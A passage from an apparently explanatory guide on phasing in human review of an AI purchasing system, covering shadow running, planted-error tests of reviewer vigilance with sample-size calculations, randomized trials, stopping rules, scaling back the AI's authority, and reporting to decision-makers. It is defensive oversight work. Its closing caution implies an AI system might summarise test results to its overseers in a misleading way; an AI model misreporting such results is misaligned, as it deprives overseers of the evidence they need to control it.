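A firm can introduce a defence in stages, so that it finds weaknesses before it relies heavily on the defence. In shadow running, reviewers read real orders and record what they would decide, while the firm keeps buying as before. They should still stop an order if they find a serious error. After a month or two, the firm knows how many orders reviewers can read properly and how often they are overloaded, which gives it the weights for the transport formula. It won't learn how managers evade the rule, because the rule isn't being enforced yet.

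The firm can then start planting errors in orders that its payment system is set to block. Reviewers should know that the firm does this but not when. The planted errors need to resemble real ones. They should also be rare, because reviewers who expect an error in every tenth form will read more carefully than usual.

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of planted errors at first, and the firm wants to know whether this has fallen to 60% a year later. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number it needs in each group is:

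(1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4))² ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 81.1, or 82 errors after rounding up

Here 0.7 is the average of the two catch rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Ten reviewers who each receive two planted errors a month would take just over four months to see 82. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take 294 planted errors in each group, so a small firm can't expect to notice a slow decline quickly.

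The formula also treats every planted error as independent, but some reviewers are better than others, so one person's results may be correlated. The firm might use different people in the two groups and give each person eight errors. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, each group then needs about 140 errors, spread over 18 reviewers. Testing the same people twice reduces this problem.

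The third stage is a trial of the rule in half of the firm's offices, chosen at random. The firm should first write down its prediction, such as the 10 points from the transport formula. If the trial shows only 4 points, the firm can look at light and heavy weeks separately. Suppose workload was as expected, but the rule's effect was 12 points instead of 30 in light weeks and 2 instead of 5 in heavy weeks. Then the formula's weights were right but the rule worked less well than in the simulation, so the firm should look for overturned refusals, split orders and managers who have stopped checking. A surge of orders just below £50,000 would be a strong sign of splitting. The trial needs to last long enough for these habits to develop, probably a year or more.

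If the trial succeeds, the firm can extend the rule to more offices, with a stopping rule set in advance. It might halt the expansion if reviewers catch 53 or fewer of the latest 82 planted errors. A team that still catches 80% of errors would trigger this about once in a thousand checks, while a team that had fallen to 60% would trigger it about 83% of the time. Less careful stopping rules raise too many false alarms. For example, running a 5% test on new data every month would give the firm a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

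The firm also has to decide what happens when the stopping rule triggers. Abandoning review would leave the AI system with even less supervision, so it makes more sense to reduce the system's authority until reviewers recover. In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, Dixon (2026) proposes a method for gradually raising or lowering an AI system's authority as evidence about its reliability comes in. The organisation acts on a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from a separately validated fallback process. So far, Dixon has tested the method only on synthetic data and replays of past markets. Averaging also works better for the size of an investment than for a contract, which a firm either signs or doesn't. A purchasing firm could instead raise or lower the limit on the size of orders the AI system may place alone.

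Any such plan needs staff who can still make purchases without the AI system, so the firm should have an office work without the system for a few days each quarter, starting well before the plan is needed.

### What to tell decision-makers

Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers like to list threats to a conclusion, because doing so looks prudent, but are slower to state the assumptions that would justify applying it, because every stated assumption invites criticism. Decision-makers need those assumptions, since they often know things about their organisation that the designer doesn't. For the invented firm, the main paragraph of a report could read:

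"We expect the review rule to cut bad approvals by about 10 percentage points compared with having no rule. The simulation gave 25 points, but we reduced this because your reviewers have a heavy workload 80% of the time. Random variation in the simulation alone could put the figure anywhere from 4 to 16 points. We assume that managers can't overturn refusals. If they overturn half of all refusals, we expect a cut of about 5 points. We haven't tested what happens if a competitor delivers faster. This estimate applies only to the current version of the AI system."

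A manager who reads this can object that refusals are overturned all the time, which is the kind of information a designer needs. The rest of the report should give the source and date of the workload figures, the staff time the rule takes, the delays it causes, and every scenario in which it failed. It should also state which stages of real-world testing the rule has passed, because a decision-maker may reasonably approve a trial on evidence that would not justify adopting the rule everywhere.

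Finally, the report should name the person who can halt the expansion and describe how they will get the results of the planted-error tests. That person shouldn't rely on the AI system to summarise those results, or have a bonus that depends on finishing the expansion on time.
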